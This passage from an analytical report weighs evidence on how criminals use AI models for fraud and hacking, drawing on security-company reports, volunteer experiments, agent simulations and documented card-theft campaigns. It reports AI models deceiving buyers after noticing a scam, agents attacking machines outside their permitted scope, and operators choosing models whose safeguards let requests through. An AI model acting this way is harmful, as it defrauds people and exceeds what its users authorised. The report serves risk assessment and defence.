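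The download figure is harder to use because one person may download a model many times, and automated systems fetch copies too. It also doesn't distinguish fraudsters from the hobbyists, novelists and security researchers who want models that don't refuse.

### What the security companies report

In 2026, several companies published broader accounts of criminal AI. Most of the companies agree that criminals adapt existing models and rarely build their own, but they disagree about which models criminals prefer.

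In *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), Check Point Research found forum members at every skill level trying to run models on their own machines, mainly to avoid bans and keep their work private. They were disappointed with the results and put the cost of a good private set-up at between $5,000 and $50,000. An established seller of attack tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive". Commercial models remained the better choice even for people with plainly criminal aims.

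ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes a shift the other way, towards uncensored open-weight models. Forum members accepted weaker results because these models behaved predictably, ran privately and didn't depend on a provider keeping an account open. ReliaQuest still thinks safeguards do some good, since they push criminals from the best models to weaker ones.

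The two accounts may differ because they cover different periods. Check Point's material comes from January and February, and two of the uncensored models it saw people installing date from 2023, so some of the disappointment was with very old software. ReliaQuest's posts mention models from the middle of 2026, by which time the best open-weight models had improved a great deal. The choice of model probably also depends on the job. A gang that sends scam messages in bulk needs a model that is good enough and always available, whereas someone writing complex software gains more from a stronger one.

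Some criminals still pay for the strongest models. ReliaQuest found a seller offering accounts from the programmes that let vetted security professionals use frontier models with fewer restrictions. The price started at $140 and rose to $600, which the seller attributed to high demand. If the sales were real, the price roughly shows how much more a frontier model was worth to those buyers than one they could download for free. But ReliaQuest couldn't verify the sales, and the Cambridge data includes fake offers of Claude access, so these offers may be fake too. Rapid7 also describes a growing trade in stolen AI accounts, which would give criminals access to frontier models without stealing the weights.

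Sophos, in *AI in the underground*, is the most careful about what its material can prove. It says that it hasn't tested the tools it describes, that only a limited number of criminals have built generative AI into their work, and that sellers use AI as a marketing label. In one case a forum administrator advertised a tool, claiming to have refined it with Claude, in almost the same words that someone else had posted on X the day before. Sophos also saw more offers to hire or team up with AI specialists from January onwards, which suggests that some criminals now take the technology seriously enough to pay for skills.

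In February, Google reported that state-backed hackers had used Gemini for research, translation and coding in the last months of 2025, but it found no case in which Gemini gave them abilities that changed the threat. But in May, according to ThreatDown, Google identified what it believed to be the first case of criminals using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw.

Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives the largest number, more than 22 million posts between January and June that discussed or advertised AI for criminal purposes. (This figure is unrelated to ThreatDown's 22 million downloads.) Flashpoint used software to find the posts in its collection of forums and chat channels. It also notes that sellers spam heavily, and a seller who posts the same advertisement in a thousand channels adds a thousand posts to the total.

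| Source | What it counted or observed | What inflates or limits it | What the publisher sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashpoint | 22 million posts on AI and crime, January to June 2026 | Repeated advertisements; sorting by software | Threat intelligence |
| ThreatDown | 6,644 models with "uncensored" or similar labels; 22 million downloads in 30 days | Legitimate users; repeat downloads | Protection for company computers |
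| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 models without safeguards | Includes ordinary base models | Nothing |
| Hughes and colleagues | 97,895 threads mentioning AI, to December 2025 | Open communities only | Nothing |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Misuse of Gemini and related attacks | Mostly Google's own users | AI models; threat intelligence |
| Check Point Research, Sophos, ReliaQuest, Rapid7 | Selected posts, advertisements and tools | Analysts chose the examples | Security products and services |

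Security companies' reports can be right despite their commercial interests. These companies see attacks that academics never will, and ThreatDown's conclusion that most criminal AI is rented or fake does little to help it sell protection. The commercial interests show more in how the companies frame their findings. ThreatDown tells readers they have six months to prepare and recommends the kinds of monitoring it offers. Flashpoint warns that criminals are moving out of sight and recommends intelligence from hard-to-reach sources, which it sells. Google has conflicting incentives, because it sells threat intelligence but also wants customers to think Gemini is safe.

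### Criminals whom nobody sees

Every source of threat intelligence misses certain people, and an assessor who knows which ones can tell what a lack of evidence is worth.

A provider sees only its own users. Google can watch a state-backed group work with Gemini for weeks and then lose track of it when the group switches to another company or a downloaded model. If every provider reported less abuse, criminals might have given up or gone elsewhere, and we couldn't tell which from the reports alone. Providers also have trouble judging requests that look harmless. Google found malicious software that sent Gemini requests for pieces of code that probably would not have looked criminal without the surrounding program.

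When someone runs a model on a private computer, the public trace ends at the download, which doesn't show who the person was or what they did next. This is the largest gap in the evidence for decisions about mid-sized models, because they fit on private machines. Providers' reports will therefore tend to make frontier hosted models look like the main tool of crime, even if criminals use small downloaded models more.

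Open forums are a poor guide to what organised groups use. Hughes and colleagues studied communities that anyone can join, and they say that invite-only groups and larger gangs may behave differently. In their data, talk of using AI in corporate fraud was mostly speculation about news stories, which they take as a sign that such activity, if it exists, belongs to more professional operations. Check Point found that the more capable criminals leave far fewer traces on open forums, and Sophos notes that some criminals may stay out of forum discussions and experiment quietly. A lack of forum discussion is therefore decent evidence about beginners, who go to forums to ask for help, but weak evidence about gangs with their own programmers.

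Even the finished product may not show that AI helped make it. Check Point's analysts first thought a team had spent several months building VoidLink, an advanced piece of malicious software. A single developer had built it with a commercial AI coding tool, which the analysts learned only because the developer's planning files leaked.

These gaps lead observers to underestimate criminal use, while advertising leads them to overestimate it. Sellers invent features, copy each other's claims and reuse the names of defunct products, so a report that repeats their descriptions will credit criminals with tools that don't work. The two errors don't cancel out, because advertisements exaggerate what beginners can buy, while skilled groups that stay silent may be getting more from AI than anyone has recorded.

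Hughes and colleagues partly answer this. They argue that criminals have always turned useful methods into products, so if AI had changed hacking, guides, tools and services should have spread on the forums even if the inventors kept quiet. This argument is reasonable and held up well until the end of 2025. It has weakened since, because the 2026 reports show some trade of that kind, in specialist labour, privileged accounts and ready-made add-ons for AI coding tools.

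### Grading a report

Six questions are enough to grade most reports on criminal AI.

1. What did the researchers count, and could one person or one advertisement appear many times?
2. Which criminals could not have shown up in the data?
3. Did anyone test the tools or examine their code, or does the evidence consist of what sellers and users claim?
4. What would the criminals have used without AI, or with an older model?
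5. Does the publisher sell a remedy for the problem it describes?
6. When did the data end, and which models were available then?

Flashpoint's findings are useful to compare with those of Hughes and colleagues at Cambridge, because their data overlap for the first half of 2026 and they disagree. Flashpoint says that unsophisticated criminals can now produce scam messages and parts of malicious programs almost instantly. Hughes and colleagues say that beginners still get little from AI.

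| Question | Flashpoint | Hughes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they counted | 22 million posts, found by software | 3,202 threads, then 575 more, read by researchers |
| Who is missing | People who don't post, including users of private models | Closed groups and people who don't post |
| Tests of the tools | None cited | None; relies on users' accounts of success and failure |
| Comparison | None | Ready-made scripts, web searches |
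| Interest | Sells the monitoring it recommends | Sells nothing; openly sceptical of AI hype |
| Date | January to June 2026 | To 10 July 2026, with a small sample for 2026 |

On beginners, the Cambridge study is clearly the better evidence. It compares people's accounts of trying the tools with the scripts they already had. Flashpoint's total shows that criminals often discuss AI and are often sold it, which nobody disputes. Generating part of a malicious program is also much easier than carrying out an attack, so both claims could be literally true.

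The disagreement over private models is harder to settle. Flashpoint says that criminals used to work out AI problems together in public and now know enough to run uncensored models on their own machines. Hughes and colleagues also saw talk of criminal chatbots decline from early 2024, but they link the decline to the tools' limited usefulness and a move to mainstream models. Fewer posts would fit either explanation. ReliaQuest's review and the growth in uncensored uploads give Flashpoint's explanation some support, but the rise in public recruitment that Sophos saw suggests that many criminals still need help.

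Police could settle much of this. An arrested fraudster's computer shows which models its owner had downloaded and often what they asked for, even if they never posted on a forum. If investigators published such findings in bulk, with the date and type of crime, an assessor could choose a baseline from what criminals had installed. Until then, the reasonable course is to assume that organised groups can use the best open-weight model, even without forum posts to prove it, and to be more sceptical of claims that AI has made beginners dangerous.

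## Measuring what models add to fraud

On average, a fraudster who approaches a stranger earns p × L − c, where p is the chance that the stranger pays, L is the amount paid and c is the cost of working on that person. A model that writes more persuasive messages raises p, and one that replaces a human worker lowers c. Researchers can't separate the two effects using forum posts or national loss figures, so the best evidence comes from experiments.

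Researchers have tried three methods. Some grade a model's answers to a fraudster's questions to see whether it will help and whether the help is usable. Others send messages to study volunteers, which comes closest to measuring p. In the newest experiments, a model runs a whole scam against invented victims, which gives an estimate of c.

### Grading the answers

The largest graded test is AISI's *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, February 2026). The researchers questioned 14 models about romance scams, identity theft and CEO fraud. Working with police and policy experts, they divided each crime into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, and wrote two questions for each stage. They prepared versions for a lone beginner, a lone criminal with technical skills and an organised group. Half the conversations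 were openly criminal, and half gave an innocent-sounding reason for the same questions. Across all the model settings, this came to 1,674 conversations of 12 questions each, or 20,088 evaluations, and they ran each one five times.

Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, graded the answers on two scales from 1 to 6. The actionability scale measures how close an answer comes to something a criminal could use immediately. A refusal scores 1, general information 2, a draft that needs work 3, ready-to-use material 4, and tools that carry out parts of the crime 5 or 6. The information access scale measures how much an answer adds to what a web search would find. On actionability, 88.5 percent of answers scored 1 or 2, and on information access, 67.5 percent did.

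Only 5.6 percent of all answers scored 4 or more on actionability, compared with 22.5 percent of answers from the two uncensored models. The 5.6 percent includes the uncensored models, which gave about one in sixteen of the answers, so the figure for the other 12 models is between 4 and 5 percent. The uncensored models can account for only about a quarter of the high-scoring answers, and the rest came from models that nobody had altered. This casts doubt on a claim in the AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary for general readers, that nearly all the high-scoring answers came from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards.

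On the innocent-sounding questions, Llama 3.1 8B Uncensored, an altered version of a Meta model with only 8 billion parameters, had the highest average for actionability, 3.26. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far more capable, had the lowest, 1.45. Larger and newer models showed no clear tendency to score higher. The scale therefore reflects willingness to answer much more than ability, since a refusal scores 1 however well the model could have answered. Even an average of 3.26 corresponds to a draft that needs work. Uncensored models also kept some of the original models' habits. One of them, asked for a fake dating profile's life story, supplied it and added a reminder to be authentic and honest.

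The information access scores are less well supported. Experts judged what a search would have found, but Mai and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tried to collect the same material with a search engine. Fraud specialists know what to search for and may overestimate what a beginner would find, in which case the scores understate how much a model helps beginners. The grader may also have mistaken tidy answers for useful ones, which would make the scores overstate that help.

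The questions also stayed the same whatever the model replied, whereas a criminal who got a vague answer would press for more. The team tried only simple ways of getting past safeguards. The test doesn't show that models make fraud more persuasive or less work, because no potential victim read the material and nobody measured how much work it saved. It does show that a free model small enough for a home computer can give a fraudster more usable material than much stronger hosted models, because the stronger models usually refuse.

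### Emails to volunteers

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient, which used to require someone to research each target. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested whether a model could do that work in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. They recruited 101 people, mainly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, for a study of "targeted marketing emails", and explained the real purpose afterwards. Each volunteer received one of four kinds of email, with a link that recorded clicks.

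| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email | 12% |
| Tailored by human experts | 54% |
| Tailored by AI without human help | 54% |
| Tailored by AI with human help | 56% |

The automated emails look more than four times as effective as an ordinary scam email. But the human experts achieved the same rate, so the improvement comes from tailoring the email, whoever does it. The AI did save labour by searching the web for information about each volunteer, writing a profile that was accurate in 88 percent of cases and composing the email. Heiding and colleagues estimate that this makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

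Each group had about 25 people, which is enough to show that tailored emails beat ordinary ones but too few to show that AI and human experts do equally well. The true difference between AI and the experts could be about 25 points in either direction.

The trial mainly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading hosted models of 2024. The researchers also tried Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, but sent none of its emails to volunteers because they had too few people to compare models and thought Claude's emails were the best. The trial therefore provides no direct evidence about mid-sized models, but it does provide a fair amount of indirect evidence. By February 2026, a downloadable model that fits on a gaming graphics card had roughly caught up with the best model of December 2024, so today's mid-sized models are probably at least as capable overall as the two in the trial. General ability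 isn't the same as skill at writing phishing emails, but nothing suggests that a short personal email needs abilities these models lack.

The click rates are a poor guide to real crime. Proofpoint, an email security company, looked at millions of test scam emails that its clients sent to their own employees and found that 5.8 percent succeeded, according to the news report *We set out to craft a phishing scam*. Mai and colleagues cite a later test in which 11 percent of older volunteers fell for AI-written emails. Volunteers in the spear-phishing trial had signed up to receive emails and told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which made it easier for the software to find the right person. A criminal would often start with less information. Many people who click a link would also stop before typing a password or sending money.

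Defenders can use the same models. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 381 emails as suspicious or legitimate with 97.25 percent accuracy and no false alarms. If email providers screen messages this way, fewer automated scam emails will reach people, so a click rate measured among people who received every email overstates what a gang would achieve.

### A week of conversation

A fraudulent email may need only one quick decision from the victim, but many of the most damaging frauds take weeks. In romance baiting, criminals build a friendship or romance online and steer the victim into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested the friendship stage on 22 people. Each volunteer chatted by text with two partners for seven days, believing both to be human. One was a university employee with six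 hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

The AI persuaded 46 percent of volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18 percent (about four). Volunteers also reported significantly more trust in the AI. This is the only experiment described here in which a model persuaded real people better than its human competitors did. However, those humans were office workers with a day or two of practice, while scam workers have months of practice and face punishment if they fail.

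Some of the AI's advantage may have come from how much attention it could give each volunteer. They sent it between 70 and 80 percent of their messages and described it as a good listener who took an interest in everything they said. A person could give one friend that much attention, but a scam worker with dozens of conversations open can't. If attention explains most of the gap, a gang could have closed it without AI by assigning more workers to each victim, and the model just makes that much attention affordable.

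The sample is too small to show how large the gap is. If three volunteers had decided differently about the AI's app, seven people would have installed it, compared with four who installed the human partner's. The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some volunteers may have preferred one of them. The study required volunteers to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so it skipped the stage when most real targets ignore the message. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

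Gressel and colleagues also ran commercial safety filters over simulated romance-baiting conversations, and the filters correctly identified none of them. This is understandable, because a conversation about someone's day, taken alone, contains nothing wrong. The provider of a hosted model would probably detect more of these scams by looking for one customer who runs dozens of invented personas at once.

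### Labour in scam compounds

How much a model saves depends on what the work costs now. To find out, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds, the guarded sites in Southeast Asia where criminal companies run online fraud. Most of the insiders (115) were low-level workers, the majority of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

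In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 percent made contact with victims and built their trust, often by copying messages from scripts. The remaining 13 percent managed the operation, ran its technology, laundered the proceeds and took over once a victim was ready to invest. Insiders consistently said senior staff handled this last stage because a mistake could waste weeks of work. Other inputs were cheap by comparison. One trafficked worker had heard that a copy of a fake investment website cost a little over $200.

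The 87 percent do repetitive, text-based work that is well suited to a language model. In 34 interviews from late 2024 onwards, every insider said that compound staff used ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies. Bosses banned Chinese models because they feared the Chinese government would be watching. Nobody described a scam that ran without human workers. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than a commercial model.

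Providers and journalists have found the same mixture of people and software. OpenAI (2025) banned a group of accounts, apparently based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate and write short messages for romance and investment scams. The operators seemed to work mainly in Chinese and also had it write Japanese and English. In the Associated Press investigation *Four days to make victims fall in love*, Kinetz (2026) describes an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He said he typically chatted with more than 100 people in a shift while supervisors patrolled with electric batons. Records he smuggled out show some 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in one month, or more than 1,600 a day, so most of them can't have received more than a few messages from him. His software used AI models from American companies.

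By then, AI let this man approach far more people in far more languages than he could have alone, but he was still a captive worker whom the compound had to house and guard. The records can't show how many of the 50,000 lost money, or how many he would have reached with an ordinary translation program and a list of ready-made openings.

Anthropic found scammers who had created fake dating apps and filled them with more than 4,700 AI personas, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. The personas interacted with 25,000 people. A scam compound would have needed a large staff to play that many characters, so this looks like a clear case of software replacing labour. However, the 25,000 figure doesn't show how many people paid.

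### Running the whole scam

*Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026), published on 3 December, is the most direct attempt to price an automated romance scam. The researchers built an artificial online world with a dating site, a social network and webmail, and ran AI agents in it. EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) gives the main results. The researchers ran 19 models ten times each and counted a run as complete if the agent emailed its target a request for a bank transfer, with payment details. Twenty-one of the 190 runs got that far, all of them with open-weight models.

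Very small models couldn't manage the task, and safeguards stopped frontier hosted models from doing it. Moderately sized open-weight models could do it and didn't refuse. A successful run cost about 20 cents in model use, and the average across runs was about 30 cents. Francis and colleagues conclude that such models could cut the cost of a romance scam by more than 90 percent compared with human labour.

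The experiment does not measure persuasion, because the researchers programmed the invented targets to comply. A real person might ignore the agent, ask for a video call or report the profile, and the dating site might close the account. Francis and colleagues suggest testing longer conversations, less cooperative targets and account bans next. They did not try to get past safeguards or tune the set-up for particular models, so a gang that put effort into this could probably do better than 21 in 190. Each model also had only ten runs, so one that never finished could still have a true completion rate of one in four.

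The estimated saving seems to conflict with the compound insiders' view that trafficked labour is cheaper. This is partly because the interviews ended in 2025, and running a model of any given ability has become much cheaper since. The insiders were also talking about commercial models, whereas a gang can run an open-weight model on its own machines. But the simulated scams were much shorter than real ones, which can take months, and longer conversations cost more.

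Saving 90 percent on conversations does not save 90 percent across the whole business. In the Myanmar division, a model that replaced every worker in the first two stages would still leave 13 percent of the staff, who are presumably better paid, and the costs of laundering money and replacing closed accounts. But a gang without captive workers needs no dormitories or guards and is much harder for police to raid, so the wages saved could be the smaller part of the benefit.

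Hosted models gave a different result on a shorter, more ordinary fraud. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), a study from the security company F-Secure, tested a scam common on second-hand marketplaces, in which the seller offers free furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Ten models played the seller against four types of buyer, from trusting to wary, in 1,200 conversations. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of them (61 percent). The table shows seven of the ten models.

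| Model | Weights | Payments from the three easier buyers (of 90) | Payments from the wary buyer (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Open | 80 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 90 | 12 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Open | 88 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | Hosted only | 90 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Hosted only | 78 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Hosted only | 25 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | Hosted only | 0 | 0 |

Qwen has 27 billion parameters, few enough to run on a gaming graphics card. It collected about as many payments from the easier buyers as OpenAI's much stronger model did, but it nearly always failed against the wary buyer, who wanted proof that the seller was a real, traceable person. Kimi succeeded in 19 of 30 conversations with the wary buyer by inventing a name or phone number. This might mean that larger models are better at deceiving careful people, or that Kimi was easier to fool than Qwen, since each model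 also played its own buyer.

For the same reason, the 61 percent is not an estimate of the success rate with real people. The buyers were models told to want the furniture and to pay once certain conditions were met, and they knew they were in a simulation. Squire says the rates aren't comparable to those of human buyers. The study does show that the conversations cost little. Playing both sides of all 1,200 cost $18.12, about 2.5 cents per payment, and a scammer would pay only for the seller's side. For four of the open-weight models, the cost was under half a cent per payment, compared with a fee of $35 or $70.

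Squire's hosted models were much more willing to take part in fraud than those in *Cheap Date?*. The most likely reason is the type of fraud. Charging for delivery is normal, while a stranger from a dating site who asks for a bank transfer is a familiar warning sign. In 133 conversations the seller model identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages but took the money anyway, in some cases because it had decided that it was an honest seller who would deliver. Claude Opus behaved better, and in 88 conversations it protected the buyer without refusing the task, by agreeing that payment could wait until the furniture arrived.

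A gang that wants to run small, ordinary-looking frauds can use many hosted models as they are, and has little need to steal or download one. For a long romance scam, it would do better with a downloadable model. Tests that only count refusals would miss much of this fraud, because most of the sellers that took the money and most of the buyers who avoided paying were in conversations where the model never refused.

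### Cloned voices

A language model writes text, and separate speech software turns it into a voice. That software can copy a particular person's voice from a recording. There is much less evidence on what AI voices add to fraud than on what AI text adds. AISI's test left voices out, the volunteers in the other two studies saw only written messages, and the FBI doesn't count cloned voices separately from other AI-related crime.

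In the experiment closest to this subject, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024, *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*) built agents that carried out telephone scams, such as taking over a bank account, using synthetic voices that imitated no real person. The agents succeeded in 36 percent of attempts overall, with rates from 20 to 60 percent depending on the scam. For many of the scams, most failures came from mistakes in transcribing speech. One scam that ended with a transfer of cryptocurrency took about two minutes and cost 12 cents. Automated calls were therefore already cheap with the models of 2024, but the experiment tested whether agents could complete the scams, not whether they persuade people better than human callers do.

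The best recent evidence from real crime comes from the compound interviews. Most of the 34 insiders interviewed about AI described fake faces or voices as a routine part of the work. Staff used them mainly in short video calls, to reassure victims that the person in the photographs existed. Before this software, compounds could hire attractive stand-ins for these calls, and some still do. With the software, a compound doesn't need to hire a stand-in, and one worker can play many characters.

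Copying a particular person's voice gives criminals something that extra workers wouldn't. A gang can hire somebody who sounds like a plausible girlfriend, but it can't easily hire somebody who sounds like the victim's daughter or the company's finance director. Even so, British losses to CEO fraud, where a clone of the boss's voice ought to be especially useful, fell in 2025. Bank checks may have hidden a real effect, but the fall counts against the idea that cloned voices had already transformed this type of fraud.

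In voice-cloning fraud, a separate program produces the voice, so protecting a mid-sized language model's weights would not restrict access to the cloning software. The language model matters only if a gang also wants it to hold the conversation.

### Cheap labour and new skill

Most of the gain in these experiments comes from cheap labour, which matters more for some frauds than others, as the formula for a fraudster's earnings shows. In an invented example of the delivery scam, 3 percent of targets pay $70 and each target takes $3 of a worker's time. The gang earns $2.10 per target and spends $3, so it loses 90 cents. If a model does the work for 30 cents, the gang makes a profit of $1.80 per target. It then breaks even if about one target in 230 pays, compared with about one in 23 before. People who were too poor or too careful to be worth a worker's time become worth approaching.

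A romance scam that takes $50,000 from each victim, succeeds with 1 percent of its targets and spends $100 of labour on each target makes $400 per target. Free labour would add at most $100 to that, whereas doubling the share of targets who pay would add $500. So in frauds that take large sums from each victim, better persuasion is worth more per target than cheaper labour. Cheaper labour still helps a gang that has more targets than its workers can handle, because the gang can then pursue all of them unless it runs short of bank accounts to receive the money.

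There is limited evidence that models give fraudsters new skills, meaning the ability to do things they couldn't do before at any reasonable price. Translation comes closest among the uses of text models. It let Chinese-speaking scammers chat in Japanese, but free translation websites already offered a rougher version. Copying a specific voice is a stronger example, though none of these studies measured its effect. The experiment with 22 volunteers hints that a model might also be more persuasive than an ordinary worker. If a larger trial using real scammers' methods confirmed that, there would be much more reason to worry about long frauds.

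Free downloadable models already supply cheap labour for fraud, so another mid-sized model adds little labour. But persuasion or a new skill might still improve with each stronger model, in which case a model well ahead of the downloadable ones would add more.

None of the trials on people compared a mid-sized model with a stronger one. Heiding and colleagues had an open-weight model ready but too few volunteers to test it. To reliably distinguish a 54 percent click rate from a 44 percent one, a trial would need about 390 people in each group, nearly four times as many as their whole study had.

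## Measuring what models add to cybercrime

Researchers can measure uplift more precisely in hacking than in fraud, because they can give volunteers a practice network to attack and check how far each person gets. Two trials, one begun in 2025 and one from 2026, reached very different results. The models improved between the trials, but the trials also tested different people in different ways.

### People with and without a model

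RAND, an American research organisation, ran the earlier trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026 to find out how much AI helps lower-skilled attackers. According to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 people attempted exercises in network operations, taking over operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half had AI tools and half had none.

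In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported that the AI made no statistically significant difference. Participants generally struggled even with its help and almost never solved the harder exercises. The trial could still have missed a modest benefit, because a trial with about 78 people in each group can reliably detect a difference of about 22 percentage points in a success rate near one half but will often miss smaller ones.

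Sperisen and colleagues then compared the performance of people and AI agents, which run programs and carry out tasks themselves. They concluded that the AI of April 2026 made hacking ability much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. A likely reason is that beginners often can't carry out a chatbot's advice or tell when it is wrong, while an agent does the work itself. But this comparison doesn't directly measure how much a novice gains by directing an agent.

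Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, measured what people gain from an agent running on an open-weight model. They recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by their experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. One member of each pair, chosen at random, got an AI coding agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a fast, low-cost model. The other had the same computer and target but no AI.

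Each participant had eight hours to attack their own copy of the same simulated network, and only its outer section was reachable from outside. Security experts scored each weakness that a participant proved, from 1 point for a piece of information to 8 for full control of a machine. Yu and colleagues also ran the model once on the same network without human guidance.

| Result | 20 people with the model | 20 people without AI | Model alone, one run |
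|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of weaknesses proved | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Got into the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Attacked machines outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The most important gain for a criminal is in the fourth row, because valuable data usually sits on the internal network. The model alone scored well by finding many weaknesses in the outer section, but it never got past that section. People working with the model got past it more than four times as often as people without AI. They intervened 1,131 times in total, most often in the stage after the first break-in. Testing the model alone can therefore understate what a person could do with it.

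The trial measured the gain over having no AI, so its results belong with the fixed baseline. Most attackers would no longer go back to working without AI. In a survey that Yu and colleagues ran alongside the trial, 159 of 167 people with penetration testing experience had used AI tools in the past year. If DeepSeek's model disappeared, they would switch to another one, and the trial didn't measure how much worse off that would leave them.

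Some participants did well without AI. One of them got the highest individual score, and the group without AI also proved 16 weaknesses that nobody in the AI group found, 11 of them serious. The participants with AI made 505 attempts on machines they had no permission to attack, compared with 8 by those without it. Criminals don't care about permission, but an agent that strays from its target may raise alarms or damage what they hoped to steal.

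### Testing models without people

Government testers have mostly measured what models can do on their own. AISI's 70 short hacking exercises range from tasks for a technically minded non-specialist to tasks that need ten years' experience. AISI found that GLM-5.2's four-month lag held at every level. Open-weight models also cost much less for the same result. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per exercise and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents on exercises that both always solved.

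The gap is much wider on the hardest tasks. UK AISI and CAISI tested whether Kimi K3 could turn each of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code in web pages into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But it never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine, while the strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

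On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the full attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. The network had no defenders, agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route to the end, so even a complete run is weak evidence that a model could break into a well-defended company. Kimi K3 might do considerably better against a small firm with nobody watching its systems.

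The testers switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. A thief who stole the weights could get something close to those results, but a paying customer would still face the safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. So for a criminal choosing between services, the practical gap is smaller than the gap in scores.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found the same pattern with other tests. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Kimi K3 as the first open-weight model to solve any task in the company's suite of multi-stage attacks. Every publicly tested model scored zero on that suite at the end of 2025, and closed models began to solve tasks in early 2026. Kimi K3 solved no tasks in the hardest suite, which requires original research on real software.

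Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long tasks than to a lack of security knowledge. That fits the trial by Yu and colleagues, where human guidance made up for much of what the model lacked. Kimi K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 70 times what fits on a top gaming graphics card, so most criminals who want to use it will have to rent it from someone.

### Six hundred thousand payment cards

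The clearest public case of crime with open-weight models came to light in September 2026. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes an operator who used three free, open-source agent programs to attack online shops. Sela's employer, the security company Gambit, had recovered a server the operator was using. Between 10 and 15 September, the operator launched 105 attacks and got into at least 27 companies. The stolen data included more than 600,000 unexpired payment cards, all from two of the companies.

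The operator used different models for different jobs. GLM-5.2, and later DeepSeek V4 Pro, searched for weaknesses. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Yu and colleagues tested, carried out attacks from start to finish. Anthropic's hosted Opus 4.6 ran the campaign, gave tactical advice and did some of the hacking. The operator typed 1,951 short instructions over 260 sessions, only a few for each target.

Sela estimates the total cost at $12,000 to $18,000, or two to three cents per card. A completed search of one target cost $25.46 on average and took a little over four hours. A hired specialist who needed as long and charged a hypothetical $50 an hour would cost about $217.

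Weaker models did most of this, so it probably didn't require a stronger one. It is less clear whether a weaker model could have replaced Opus 4.6. According to Sela, the operator used Opus 4.6 because newer models refused the requests, so safeguards kept the best models out of the campaign. On AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in short exercises but fell behind in long attacks. An operator without any Anthropic model could therefore have carried on, perhaps with more failed attacks and more work of their own.

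Without the models, criminals could have done the same with existing tools and more time, but against fewer victims. They have stolen card details from online shops for many years, and a skilled crew that happened to choose the right two companies would have got all 600,000 cards. The models let one operator try a great many companies in a few weeks, though most yielded no cards. The fraud experiments found the same saving in labour.

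The evidence is good but incomplete. Sela's team found stolen data on the server and confirmed some of the break-ins on live websites. For the rest, it relied on the agents' logs, after checking that many of the claims in them were true. Records of 57 of the 105 attacks were gone. Nobody has established how much money the operator made. In at least one case, the agent's clean-up routine destroyed the victim's data, which did not benefit the operator.

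Constantin (2026), in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*, notes that the operator reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many providers. Anyone can download the GLM and DeepSeek models, but this operator rented them, so a company could in principle have noticed and closed the account. Later that year, *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026), by another security company, SOCRadar, described a similar theft in which two of the same agent programs broke into three payment processors from a server and took 737,793 cards.

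### One hacker and fourteen companies

The hacker Uren describes, who had 14 victims, used only hosted models. Security researchers at OALABS reconstructed his work from his recorded sessions after he left his files on someone else's server. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that his instructions were vague and that Claude filled in the gaps, from finding weaknesses to collecting the data. He also asked Claude to edit his CV, which gave the researchers his full name and location.

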